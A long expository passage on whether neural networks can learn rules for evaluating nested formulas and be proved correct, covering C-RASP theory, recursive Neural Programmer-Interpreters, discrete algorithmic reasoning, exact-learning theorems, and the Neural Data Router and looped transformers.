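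Length-generalisation theory is an attempt to describe that bias for transformers. It builds on RASP, a programming language whose basic operations a transformer can carry out. In 2024 Hattie Zhou and colleagues published a conjecture based on RASP-L, a restricted version that leaves out operations that are hard for transformers to learn. They proposed that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out even shorter programs that work only on short inputs.

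C-RASP, a related language, makes it possible to prove results of this kind. Its programs can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. They can then add and compare these counts and combine the results with AND, OR and NOT. For example, a short C-RASP program can determine whether a string of round brackets of any length is balanced, by checking that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end.

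Xinting Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for tasks with a C-RASP program, an idealised learner generalises to all lengths once its training examples are long enough. Jiang and colleagues extended the result to chains of thought. The idealised learner sees every input up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all. Actual training uses a sample of inputs and adjusts the weights gradually, and it isn't guaranteed to find the simplest solution. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the examples have to be.

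Theory gives little reason for optimism about networks that evaluate nested formulas in one pass. Counting is enough to find the nesting level at any point, but not to match brackets of two kinds. For example, the string ([)] has the right number of each bracket, but the pairs cross. Evaluating a formula is similarly difficult because the network has to keep track of which operation is pending at each open level. Altabaa and colleagues proved that a C-RASP program can match two kinds of brackets up to any fixed nesting level, but no single program can do so at every level. And since C-RASP lies inside TC0, no C-RASP program can evaluate all Boolean formulas unless TC0 and NC1 are equal. A network trained on three levels could therefore learn a program that handles only three levels.

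Altabaa and colleagues also tested these predictions. They trained small transformers on inputs of 8 to 32 symbols and tested them on up to 256, with three sizes of network and nine ways of encoding positions, which makes 27 configurations. The results for brackets were:

| Task | C-RASP prediction | Generalised to 256 symbols? |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket, at most four levels | Yes | No |
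| Two kinds, at most four levels | Yes | No |
| One kind, any number of levels | Yes | In one configuration, on one of five runs |
| Two kinds, any number of levels | No | No |

C-RASP predicted the results correctly on 13 of the 16 tasks in this test, more than any of the six other theories compared. Two of its three mistakes are in the table, and in both it overestimated the transformers. In the third, it underestimated them on a task that requires looking up an earlier symbol by its content, which real attention can do and C-RASP cannot. Even the best available theory therefore overestimates small transformers on nested brackets.

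In 2025, Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li studied how long training examples have to be, again for a learner that picks the simplest rule that fits. If the right rule is a finite automaton with s states, seeing all strings up to length 2s−2 is enough, because any wrong automaton with s or fewer states makes an error on at least one of these strings. An automaton that evaluates nested formulas has to store an operation and a partial result for each open level. In ListOps, with three operations and ten digits, each further level multiplies the number of states by roughly 30, so the worst-case training length soon becomes impractical. For context-free grammars, which can describe unlimited nesting, Chen, Ma and Li proved that no program can compute a sufficient length in general. Fully bracketed formulas are simpler than most context-free languages, so a computable bound may still exist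 for them.

### Random choices and unreadable weights

At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next token at random from that distribution. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a wrong symbol is always possible, and the chance of at least one error grows with the length of the derivation. Lima and colleagues mention this randomness as one reason a model that could in theory simulate any Turing machine may fail to do so in practice.

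Random sampling is also the easiest obstacle to remove, since the software can always take the most probable token instead. This makes the output repeatable, apart from small rounding differences between runs. But if the most probable token is wrong, the model makes the same mistake every time.

The weights are a more serious problem because they contain no written list of rules to check. Newcomb could check Halide's simplifier by giving each of its written rules to a solver. In the Computational Complexity blog post *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Lance Fortnow compares neural networks with Turing machines and writes that, for the most part, people can study either only by observing inputs and outputs. Rice's theorem rules out a general way round this for Turing machines. It states that no program can decide, for every Turing machine, whether the function it computes has a given property,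 unless all such functions have the property or none do. "Simplifies every formula correctly" is a property of this kind. Transformers with unlimited chains of thought can simulate any Turing machine, so no general method can certify them either.

A real model has a limited context, so its inputs could in principle all be tested, but there are far too many. Rice's theorem also does not rule out proving something about one particular model. Researchers have found recognisable mechanisms inside language models, such as induction heads, which are pairs of attention operations that find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what followed it. Recovering a complete rule set for rewriting would be a much larger task. Theoretical work so far has mostly dealt with turning programs into weights, which can be done for C-RASP programs, but there is no general way to turn trained weights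 back into a program. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest threshold circuits as a suitable form for describing what a trained model computes, and leave extracting these descriptions to future work.

The ambiguity of the examples is so damaging because people cannot read the learned rule from the weights. If they could, they could check whether it was the intended one, even if many other rules also fit the data. Reading the rule would be unnecessary if the examples and the learner's bias together provably determined the right one.

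### Is generality to blame?

Small specialised networks face these obstacles too, since they also learn from finite examples and their weights can be just as hard to interpret. Generality arguably makes matters worse because of inductive bias. A network designed for nested formulas can have a built-in preference for solving them from the inside out. A general model also has to suit translation, programming and conversation, so its preferences cannot be tailored to formulas.

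David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 seems to support this argument. He proved that all learning methods do equally well on inputs outside the training set, on average over every function that the data might come from. For example, suppose a function labels each of the eight three-bit strings 0 or 1, and a learner has seen six of the labels. The other two can be 00, 01, 10 or 11, all consistent with what the learner has seen. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets one of the two right on average across these four possibilities. A method can do better than chance on some functions only by doing worse on others, so its success depends on how well its bias suits the problem.

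The no-free-lunch theorem averages over every function, and almost all functions are random tables with no pattern to learn. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that real data, by contrast, tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, which means that a short program can produce them. Neural networks share this bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models assigned higher probability to simple sequences even before training. If the same bias helps with many kinds of problem, one learner can do well on all of them, and the theorem is no argument against general models.

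Term rewriting should benefit from such a bias, since the rules of arithmetic are much shorter than a table of answers. But a rule can be simple in one language and complicated in another. Parity takes one line in most programming languages but cannot be written in C-RASP, and the small transformers could not learn it. The architecture matters too. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, no single way of encoding positions generalised on every task. Relative encodings worked for looking up an earlier symbol, but only a network with no position encoding succeeded on unlimited nesting with one kind of bracket. So for small networks trained from scratch, a bias that suits one task may not suit another.

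Bias can also come from training rather than architecture. Russin and colleagues distinguish built-in bias from metalearning, in which practice on many tasks teaches a network how to learn new ones. They argue that pretraining a language model on varied text can work similarly. On this view, broad training can give a model some of the preferences that a specialist would build in, though nobody chooses those preferences directly and they are still hard to inspect.

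Rich Sutton took the case for general methods further in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over 70 years of AI research, methods that can use ever more computing power, especially search and learning, had repeatedly overtaken systems with built-in human knowledge. In his examples of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in expert knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off and general methods then did better. If term rewriting follows the same pattern, larger language models will make networks designed for formulas obsolete. The progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on multi-step arithmetic fits this prediction.

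Sutton's argument is about performance, though, and his examples come from fields in which nobody could write down a complete set of correct rules. Arithmetic does have such a set, and a hand-written rewriter already gets every formula right, so extra computing power can at best let a general model match it. Sutton also favours search, which a fixed program usually controls, so his lesson doesn't count against putting a learned model inside a hand-written loop.

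Besides providing a useful inductive bias, specialisation can shrink the set of inputs that a network has to handle. Later designs improve accuracy by narrowing what a network attends to, and some leave few enough cases to check one by one. For example, a component that computes only the leaf formulas of the arithmetic task has three operations and 199 possible values for each argument, which gives 118,803 inputs. A computer can test all of them.

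## Recursive neural programs that can be proved correct

Nobody can test a network on every addition problem, array or formula, because there are infinitely many of them. Recursion gets round this because a recursive program solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller one, so each call deals with only a small part of the whole. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) trained networks to run recursive programs, then tested them on every situation that can arise within a single call. There are finitely many such situations, so the tests prove that the networks add and sort correctly at every size. As far as Cai, Shin and Song knew, this was the first such proof for a neural program.

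### The Neural Programmer-Interpreter

Cai and colleagues started from the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI), which Reed and de Freitas introduced in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015). Its core is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the earlier steps. At each step the core receives a learned vector that identifies the current program, the program's arguments and a small view of its environment. It outputs the next program to call, that program's arguments and the probability that the current program has finished.

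When one program calls another, ordinary code saves the caller's hidden state on a stack and starts the new program with a hidden state of zeros. When the new program finishes, the code restores the caller's state.

For addition, the environment is a scratch pad with four rows, which hold the two numbers, the carries and the answer. Each row has a pointer, and the core receives only the four symbols under the pointers. The main program, ADD, calls ADD1 to add one column and LSHIFT to move the pointers left. ADD1 writes a digit of the answer and, if necessary, calls CARRY to write a 1 above the next column.

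NPI learns from execution traces, records of every call that a correct program makes on an example. After training on problems of up to 20 digits, it added numbers of up to 3,000 digits, the longest that Reed and de Freitas tried. It did less well at bubble sort, which sorts an array by repeatedly sweeping through it and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Trained on arrays of up to 20 numbers, NPI could sort arrays of up to about 60, but on longer ones its sweeps took the wrong number of steps.

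The design is somewhat general. One network learned addition, sorting and a task with images of cars, which together involve 21 subprograms. But people had to supply the subprograms, the environment and the traces for each task.

### A program that calls itself

In the original traces, ADD is a loop that calls ADD1 and LSHIFT once per column. Each call to these subprograms starts with a fresh hidden state, but ADD keeps its own from the first column to the last. On a 500-digit problem, that state goes through hundreds of updates and may become unlike any state that occurred in training. Cai and colleagues suspected that networks trained on such loops come to depend on irrelevant features of the examples, such as their length.

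They hardly changed the network. What they changed was the traces, so that ADD deals with one column and then calls ADD. For 248+137, the calls go as follows:

1. The pointers are on 8 and 7. ADD1 writes 5 and a carry of 1, LSHIFT moves the pointers, and ADD calls itself.
2. The pointers are on 4 and 3, with a carry of 1. ADD1 writes 8, LSHIFT moves the pointers, and ADD calls itself.
3. The pointers are on 2 and 1. ADD1 writes 3, LSHIFT moves the pointers, and ADD calls itself.
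4. The pointers are on end markers, so ADD stops. The answer is 385.

The actions on the scratch pad are the same as in the loop, but every call to ADD now begins with a hidden state of zeros. Only the carry, which is on the pad, remains from the earlier columns.

### The proof for column addition

The core's output depends only on the inputs it has received since the current call began, because those inputs determine its hidden state. In the recursive version, these inputs involve at most two adjacent columns. Two columns are necessary because LSHIFT moves the pointers one at a time, so for a few steps some pointers are on the old column and others are on the new one. Two columns have only finitely many possible contents, so the set V of possible input sequences is finite.

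The proof must show that for every sequence in V, the network gives the same output as a reference program known to be correct. Cai and colleagues constructed a set of addition problems that together produce every sequence in V, ran the network on them and compared each step with the reference program's trace. If the two numbers being added have the same length and no leading zeros, 20,181 problems are enough.

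That total matches a simple count. The current column has 100 possible pairs of digits, with or without an incoming carry, and the next column has another 100 pairs, which gives 20,000 cases. If there is no next column, there are 100 cases without an incoming carry and 81 with one. There are only 81 because a carry must come from a column to the right, so the current digits are the leading digits of longer numbers and are not zero.

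The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of columns left to add. If none are left, the pointers are on end markers, a case that the tests covered, so the network stops correctly. Otherwise, everything the network does before the next call to ADD depends only on two adjacent columns, and the tests covered every such pair. The network therefore writes the right digit and carry, moves the pointers and calls ADD with one fewer column left. Every call starts with a hidden state of zeros, so by the induction hypothesis the new call completes the sum correctly.

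The network is deterministic, so a step it gets right in the test is right every time it occurs. Per-step accuracy is therefore exactly 1, and errors cannot compound. This argument fails for the loop, because ADD's input sequence grows with the length of the numbers, which makes V infinite.

This method would also suit nested formulas, though none of Cai and colleagues' tasks used them. A recursive evaluator would call itself on each argument that is not yet a number, then compute the resulting leaf formula. In the arithmetic task, the tests would have to cover the 118,803 leaf formulas and the decisions about what to evaluate next.

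### Results with and without recursion

Cai and colleagues trained networks on addition, bubble sort, quicksort and topological sort. Quicksort repeatedly splits an array into smaller and larger values, and topological sort lists the points of a directed graph so that every arrow leads forwards.

| Task | Training traces | Without recursion | With recursion | Problems needed for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
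| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | No errors up to 5,000 digits | No errors up to 5,000 digits | 20,181 |
| Bubble sort | 100, arrays of up to 2 numbers | 7% at length 3, 0% from length 8 | 100% up to length 90 | 1 array of 10 numbers, for a variant |
| Topological sort | 6, graphs of 5 or 7 points | No errors up to 120 points | No errors up to 120 points | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4, arrays of 5 numbers | 73% at length 11, 3% at length 25 | 100% up to length 70 | 1 array of 10 numbers |

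On topological sort and addition, the programs with loops did as well as the recursive ones, so with this much training data recursion added only the proof. With less data, recursion also improved accuracy. When Cai and colleagues trained on a single five-point graph, the network without recursion sorted only 7% of other five-point graphs correctly, while the recursive one made no errors on graphs of up to 70 points.

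Bubble sort contains three loops, and all of them had to become recursive. When only one was recursive, accuracy was 23% on inputs of length 3 and 0% at length 8.

### What the proof assumes

The proof shows that the network behaves like the reference program, so someone must already have a correct program. It also assumes that V is complete, and a missed case would leave a gap in the proof. Cai and colleagues worked out the possible inputs from the reference program by following each action to see what the core might receive next.

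The code around the network must also be correct, and in some tasks it does much of the computation. In quicksort, the code compares two numbers and passes on only the result, so the network chooses the next step but never compares the numbers itself. The code also makes the comparisons in the version of bubble sort that Cai and colleagues verified, which is why a single array of ten numbers can cover every case. They changed an earlier version of quicksort that generalised just as well in tests, because its possible inputs were too complicated to work out.

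The method also works only if the inputs are few enough to list. Cai and colleagues note that it would not work for images of handwritten digits or recordings of speech.

### Has the programmer already solved the problem?

Someone has to write a program that solves the task to produce the traces, and the proof needs the same program as its reference. The trained network is a slower copy of existing software. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) call this kind of supervision "strong and unrealistic" in *Differentiable Exact Learning*.

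One reply is that the network generalizes beyond its training examples. After training on five one-digit sums, the recursive network could add long numbers made up of those sums. In the main experiment, it trained on 200 traces and later passed 20,181 problems that covered far more cases. This is evidence of real learning, but it isn't a reason to use the network for addition.

A more practical reply is that a network can handle inputs that are hard to program for. In Reed and de Freitas's car task, NPI moved a camera to a standard view of a 3D model, using only pixels to judge the current angle. It succeeded about 89% of the time, including on cars that were not in the training data. But Cai and colleagues' method cannot cover images, so the proof is unavailable where the network is most useful.

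In *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the supervision by having the network find its own traces by trial and error, guided by a tree search. They still provided the list of subprograms and conditions for checking whether each had succeeded. For some tasks, such conditions are much easier to write than the algorithm. Checking that an array is in order, for example, is easier than sorting it. But the objection still applies to the four tasks for which Cai and colleagues proved their programs correct.

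### Networks with a finite set of states

Recursion keeps the hidden state manageable by resetting it. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, instead restricted the network to a small, fixed set of states. Their networks run textbook algorithms on graphs, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. At every step, each point of the graph receives information from its neighbours and updates its state. The design has three restrictions:

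- The state of every point and every connection must be one of a fixed list.
- Attention is hard, with each point attending to exactly one neighbour, so it does not become diluted in larger graphs.
- Numbers such as distances stay outside the states. They only break ties between equally important neighbours, and the network can change them only by fixed operations such as adding two of them.

The next state of a point therefore depends on its current state and one message, both from finite lists. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained networks on every combination and confirmed that each led to the right state. They also checked that the attention mechanism breaks ties correctly for every pair of states. These checks prove that the network follows the algorithm on graphs of any size.

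The networks were trained on graphs of at most 16 points and tested on graphs of up to 1,600. They made no errors on any of the six tasks. A comparison network without these restrictions was tested on breadth-first search, which explores a graph layer by layer. At the largest size, it got 98.5% of the points right but no graph entirely right.

The proof covers the steps but not when to stop, because the number of steps came from running the original algorithm. Training also required the algorithm's intermediate states as hints, and even with them it is not certain to succeed. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained on breadth-first search without hints, no network got a perfect score. The best ones used their k states to number the layers of the graph and failed beyond layer k.

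*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports a similar dependence on supervision. Its network, trained on sequences of 16 numbers, carried out insertion sort perfectly on sequences of 64 and 128, but only after the researchers directly supervised an internal signal that the algorithm relies on. They conclude that the model and its training may need a lot of built-in knowledge of the algorithm.

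Hints may not always be necessary. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes an attention layer that stores information about pairs of items instead of single items. One version, trained only on answers, was still correct on inputs a thousand times larger than those in its training, on a task where ordinary attention fails. This result comes from tests and does not prove that the model is correct at every size.

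### Theorems about training

Theorems about exact learning address whether training will produce a correct network, which checking a finished network does not show. Exact learning requires the learner to apply a rule correctly to every possible input. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) attributes this criterion to Dana Angluin, and *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a high average score does not imply that a learner meets it.

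*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that two-layer networks with an infinitely wide hidden layer can be trained to learn binary addition, multiplication and permutations (rearrangements of bits) exactly. The same is proved for "subtract and branch if negative", a single instruction that is enough to write any program. A trained network's output is random because training starts from random weights, but at infinite width, neural tangent kernel theory gives formulas for its mean and variance.

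Each training example is a template that covers a few bits of the computation and specifies what they contribute to the next step. For example, one addition template maps two 1s in the same position to a 0 and a carry. Adding two 10-bit numbers takes 40 templates, compared with 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible inputs.

For any input, each bit of the mean output is a weighted sum over the templates. Templates that match the input have a positive weight w₁, and the others have a weight w₀ that is zero or negative. A positive sum counts as 1 and any other sum as 0.

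- If the correct bit is 0, no matching template sets it, so the sum is at most zero.
- If the correct bit is 1, exactly one matching template sets it. The sum is w₁ + c·w₀, where c is the number of non-matching templates that also set the bit. This is positive as long as c is less than −w₁/w₀.

For addition, −w₁/w₀ is at least 4 and c is at most 1, so the mean always gives the right bit. A single network can deviate from the mean, so Back de Luca and colleagues average the outputs of many separately trained networks. Using enough networks makes the probability of an error on any input of the given length as small as desired. The number of networks needed grows with the square of the bit length.

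Back de Luca and colleagues' theorem requires an infinitely wide network, and in their experiments they trained networks only for permutations. The templates must be encoded so that they do not interfere with each other, and together they already contain the algorithm's rules. The theorem also holds only for a fixed amount of memory, so longer numbers require retraining. Cai and colleagues' proof covers numbers of every length but applies only to a network that has already passed the tests.

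*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca et al., 2026) partly removed the size limit by using the same trained networks at every node of a graph. If no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours, the networks can learn to pass a message through graphs of any size. Algorithms that give each node its own number, such as breadth-first search, are still limited to graphs whose size depends on the number of bits available. The theorem again assumes infinite width, and the number of networks it requires grows slowly with the size of the graph. Message passing was the only algorithm in the paper simple enough to train. In theory, even small cases could require thousands of networks, though fewer were enough in practice.

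### Learning from actions alone

The method in Papazov and colleagues' 2026 paper needs less supervision than NPI and handles much longer computations. A small recurrent network moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It learns from traces of what an expert program reads, writes and does next. The traces do not include the expert's internal states or divide the task into subprograms.

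The network learned to add 5,000-digit numbers from 250 traces of decimal additions of up to three digits. It correctly performed all 50,070,010 steps needed to add two such numbers made up entirely of 9s. Another network learned to simulate Turing machines from 75 traces of five machines with inputs of up to five symbols. It then ran those five machines and five new ones without error on inputs of up to 500 symbols. The language models that Lima and colleagues tested on Turing machines usually failed within 60 transitions, though they had only a prompt and no special training.

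Even here, tests cannot prove that the network is correct. Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state controller that matches their binary addition program on every input of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of such controllers, how long the test inputs must be to reveal any difference between them.

The researchers therefore extracted a finite table of states and transitions from each trained network, for example by grouping similar hidden states. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that eight of these tables perform addition, multiplication or Turing machine simulation correctly on every valid input. The researchers verified the arguments, and a program checked the individual transitions.

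The proofs apply to the tables. They extend to the networks only if a network's hidden states never drift away from the states in its table, however long the computation runs. Papazov and colleagues have evidence for this from tests but no proof. Anyone who needs the guarantee can run the table instead of the network, since the table is an ordinary symbolic program. A network found that program, but a person still had to write the expert program that the network learned from.

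## The Neural Data Router, a transformer built for nested formulas

The Neural Data Router (NDR) learns from formulas and their final answers alone, whereas the Neural Programmer-Interpreter needs execution traces. In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) modified the transformer so that training would tend to produce a network that evaluates formulas from the inside out. The NDR generalised almost perfectly in their tests, but it did worse than GPT-4 when researchers in Padua gave it different formulas and less training data.

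### Why ordinary transformers struggle with nesting

NDR reads a whole formula at once and keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each symbol. Every layer updates all the states. The natural way to evaluate a formula is to compute the leaf formulas in the first layers, store each result in the state of its operator, and use the stored results in later layers to compute the next level out. According to Csordás and colleagues, a network needs four things to learn this procedure:

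- **The same operations in every layer.** An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so it may learn to compute MAX only in the layers where the training formulas required it. NDR uses one set of weights for all layers, as the Universal Transformer of 2019 did.
- **Enough layers.** With fewer layers than nesting levels, the network has to squeeze several operations into one layer.
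- **A way to leave a state unchanged.** An outer operator must keep its state until its arguments are ready, but an ordinary layer transforms every state.
- **A preference for nearby matches.** A formula may contain several MINs, and each argument has to find the right one.

The copy gate provides the third and geometric attention the fourth.

### The copy gate

Let h be the state of one symbol and H the states of all symbols. Each layer computes the new state h′ in four steps:

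1. a = LayerNorm(Attention(h, H) + h) collects information from other symbols. LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range.
2. u = LayerNorm(F(a)) is a candidate for the new state, where F is a small two-layer network.
3. g = σ(G(a)) is the gate. G is another small network, and σ squeezes each of its outputs into the range from 0 to 1.
4. h′ = g ⊙ u + (1 − g) ⊙ h mixes the candidate with the old state, where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry.

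If g is 0, the symbol keeps its old state exactly. g depends on information from the other symbols, so the gate can stay closed until an operator's arguments are ready. Csordás and colleagues also initialized the gate's bias to −3. Because σ(−3) is about 0.05, an untrained network mostly copies its states from layer to layer and has to learn when to change them.

### Geometric attention

In standard attention, equally good matches receive equal weight wherever they are. Geometric attention first computes a separate matching probability for every pair of symbols, P_ij = σ(k_j · q_i). Here q_i is a list of numbers that encodes what symbol i is looking for, and k_j encodes what symbol j offers. The weight that i gives to j is then

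A_ij = P_ij × ∏ (1 − P_ik), with the product taken over every k closer to i than j is.

The weight is therefore the probability that j matches and nothing closer does. If three symbols each match with probability 0.9, the nearest gets a weight of 0.9, the next 0.09 and the third 0.009. When two symbols are equally far away, the one on the right counts as closer. The formula uses only the order of distances, so it does not depend on the positions that occurred in training.

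Csordás and colleagues also had to add a learned term for direction inside σ, which lets a symbol restrict its search to its left or its right.

### A formula passing through the layers

To see how a trained network evaluates ListOps formulas, Csordás and colleagues inspected its attention weights on a formula with four levels. Split into parts, the formula is [SM A 5 B 0 7], where:

- A is [MED C 7];
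- B is [MED 8 5 8];
- C is [MIN 1 7 4 D];
- D is [MAX 2 4 0 8 9].

MED is the median, rounded down. The network has 16 attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel, and one of them connects arguments to their operators. Counting layers from 0, the main events are:

- **Layer 0:** The arguments of MAX and of the MED in B attend to their operators. The numbers 1, 7 and 4 attend to MIN, which still lacks its fourth argument.
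- **Layer 1:** A head copies 9, the result of MAX, to the MAX symbol.
- **Layer 2:** A head copies 8, the value of B, to its MED symbol.
- **Layer 3:** The MAX symbol, which now holds 9, becomes the fourth argument of MIN.
- **Layer 6:** A head copies 1 to MIN.
- **Layer 7:** Two heads bring 1 and 7 to the MED in A, whose value is 4.

The outer sum is then 4+5+8+0+7 = 24, which gives 4 modulo 10. The network processes separate branches in parallel, so the number of layers it needs depends on the nesting level, not the number of operators. It also uses a shortcut to compute MAX in only one layer here, since 9 is the largest digit and must be the answer whenever it appears.

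### The original results

Csordás and colleagues tested NDR on three tasks. One was compositional table lookup, in which the input is one of eight symbols followed by a list of functions to apply to it. Each function is a randomly generated table, so the network has to learn it from examples. The backward version lists the functions in reverse order. The training examples had up to five functions, and the test examples had nine or ten.

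The arithmetic task used addition and multiplication of single digits modulo 10, and ListOps used minimum, maximum, median and sum modulo 10. In both, the training formulas were nested up to five levels deep and the test formulas seven or eight, although the paper's appendix mentions only seven. The training sets contained 100,000 arithmetic formulas and a million ListOps formulas.

The table gives accuracy on the longer or deeper test problems, averaged over five training runs. A bidirectional LSTM reads the input in both directions.

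| Network | Lookup, forward | Lookup, backward | Arithmetic | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 100% | 100% | 82% | 57% |
| Transformer | 13% | 12% | 47% | 74% |
| Transformer with relative positions | 23% | 13% | 77% | 79% |
| Transformer with copy gate and mixed positions | 98% | 98% | 80% | 90% |
| NDR | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

Random guessing would score 12.5% on table lookup, so the ordinary transformer had learned nothing that carried over to longer lists. NDR needed both the gate and geometric attention. Geometric attention without the gate scored only about 15%, and the gate with relative positions reached 99% on the forward version but 19% on the backward one.

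The ordinary transformers had 6 to 11 layers, compared with 14 to 20 for NDR, because Csordás and colleagues could not get deeper ones to work well even on the lengths used in training. The fairest comparison is with the fourth network in the table, which had as many layers as NDR and differed mainly in its attention.

The number of layers strongly affected accuracy on longer inputs. On table lookup, NDR with eight layers was perfect on lengths seen in training but scored about 23% on longer lists. With 12 layers, it scored at least 99% on both. To choose the number of layers, Csordás and colleagues recommend multiplying the nesting level by the number of layers each operation takes, which is two for ListOps, and adding a few more. Because all layers share the same weights, the researchers could train the ListOps network with 20 layers and test it with 24.

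These tests went only two or three levels beyond the training data. The deeper formulas were also not much longer, since no formula in the arithmetic or ListOps sets exceeded 50 symbols. No one has proved that NDR follows the right procedure at every depth.

### The retests in Padua

The Padua researchers tested NDR on harder versions of these tasks. In an early experiment that Petruzzellis describes, the network was trained on formulas with one or two levels. It reached more than 85% accuracy on new formulas of familiar sizes in ListOps, arithmetic and algebra, but hardly improved on larger ones. In arithmetic and algebra, it handled extra operands better than extra levels. Petruzzellis and colleagues report that its average accuracy was similar to GPT-3.5's, an older OpenAI model, and that it did better than GPT-3.5 on the harder ListOps formulas.

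In 2025 Petruzzellis and colleagues trained NDR on levels 1 to 3 of their four tasks. Its accuracy fell sharply on deeper formulas, and GPT-4 did better overall. GPT-4 had the advantage of writing out its steps, and the researchers used its most frequent answer out of ten. NDR had only 1 to 5 million parameters and needed far less computation. It finished each test set in under half a minute, while GPT-4 took at least two hours.

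Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the decline. Like Csordás and colleagues, Petruzzellis and colleagues chose the number of layers and other settings based on accuracy on formulas deeper than those in the training set. But they changed several other conditions at once.

Harder operands may partly explain why NDR's accuracy fell in the Padua retest. The original arithmetic task has only 200 leaf formulas, one for each operation and pair of digits. The Padua version, with numbers of up to two digits, has 118,803, so the network has far more to learn before it can evaluate nested formulas. But accuracy also fell on ListOps and logic, which have few possible operands, so this cannot be the whole explanation. In an earlier version of the retest, reported in *A Neural Rewriting System to Solve Algorithmic Problems*, Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2024) found that NDR solved single-level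 arithmetic formulas almost perfectly but still failed on nested ones. They suspect that errors on leaf formulas accumulate and that the network also learns a way of combining steps that fails on deeper formulas.

The original answers were single symbols. In the 2025 retest, the network had to produce up to two symbols in arithmetic and three in algebra, which may have made those tasks harder. ListOps and logic answers were still single symbols, so this change cannot explain the decline on those two tasks.

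The tuned networks had 5 layers for ListOps, 11 for arithmetic, 17 for algebra and 19 for logic, which may have been too few for some tasks. By the original rule, the deepest ListOps formulas in the test, which have six levels, need at least 12 layers, so 5 were too few even for the three levels in training. The deepest logic formulas may also have needed more than 19. For arithmetic, 11 layers should have been enough for six levels, since one layer per operation had been enough in the original tests.

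**Less training data.** This is the only one of the four explanations that applies to every task, because the Padua training sets always had fewer formulas and fewer levels. A similar result for CRvNN, another specialised design, supports it. CRvNN combines symbols recursively and had generalised well on similar tasks. But in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained it on ListOps formulas with only one or two levels, and its accuracy fell from 67% at level 3 to 17% at level 10.

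The retests do not show how much each change contributed, but lack of data is probably an important part of the explanation. Even a design that favours the right procedure needs examples that rule out the wrong ones, and examples with three levels of nesting rule out fewer than examples with five.

Training on more levels of nesting does not help much if the design lacks a suitable bias. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a paper on transformers that fill in missing symbols, describes an eight-layer transformer trained on 200,000 ListOps expressions with up to five levels. The best version got the value of every operation right in 99.6% of expressions at level 5, but in only 33% at level 6.

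### Looped and adaptive-depth successors

NDR is an early example of what researchers now call a looped transformer. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) defines these as networks that apply a shared block of layers repeatedly to do more computation without adding weights. The number of passes can depend on the length of the input. Alternatively, developers can vary it at random during training and choose it freely at test time, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) explains.

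Csordás and colleagues also tested adaptive computation time on table lookup. This method lets the network determine when to stop, with each symbol accumulating a stopping probability until it reaches a threshold. Without the copy gate, the best such network scored 99% on the forward version, but none exceeded 45% on the backward one. The method can end a computation early but cannot delay a symbol's processing until its inputs are ready.

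Extra passes did not hurt NDR, but *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that some looped networks get worse if they run too long. For the problem of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, the paper proves how far a trained network can go beyond its training depth and when further passes do harm.

Looping alone does not enable transformers to solve nested formulas. Ito and colleagues trained standard looped transformers on formulas with one or two levels and set the number of passes for them at test time. On formulas with three levels, accuracy was 10% to 23% in arithmetic and 37% to 43% in ListOps, where guessing gives 10%. Few of these networks had learned even the training formulas well, so the exact figures mean little.

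Ito and colleagues' own design has a much stronger bias. In each pass, it:

1. counts opening and closing brackets to find the most deeply nested leaf formulas;
2. separates these formulas so that attention cannot mix their symbols;
3. adds up the symbols of each one at its operator;
4. looks up the value with a small network;
5. writes the value into the formula and leaves everything else unchanged.

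In ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), the first pass replaces both inner formulas with 1, and the second computes 1 AND 1. The network stops when no brackets remain. The last operation of each pass acts as a gate, like NDR's copy gate, but this one is either fully open or fully closed, depending on the bracket count.

For Boolean formulas, Ito and colleagues set the weights by hand and proved the network correct at every depth. Each pass preserves the formula's value and lowers its nesting level by one, so a formula with d levels takes d passes. They also trained networks of this design from random weights on formulas with nesting levels 1 and 2. Training succeeded in 28 of 30 runs across Boolean logic, arithmetic and ListOps. The successful networks made no errors on 100 formulas at each level from 3 to 30, some more than 40,000 symbols long. The largest network had only 4,416 parameters. The proof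 covers the weights set by hand, and the trained networks often had different attention weights.

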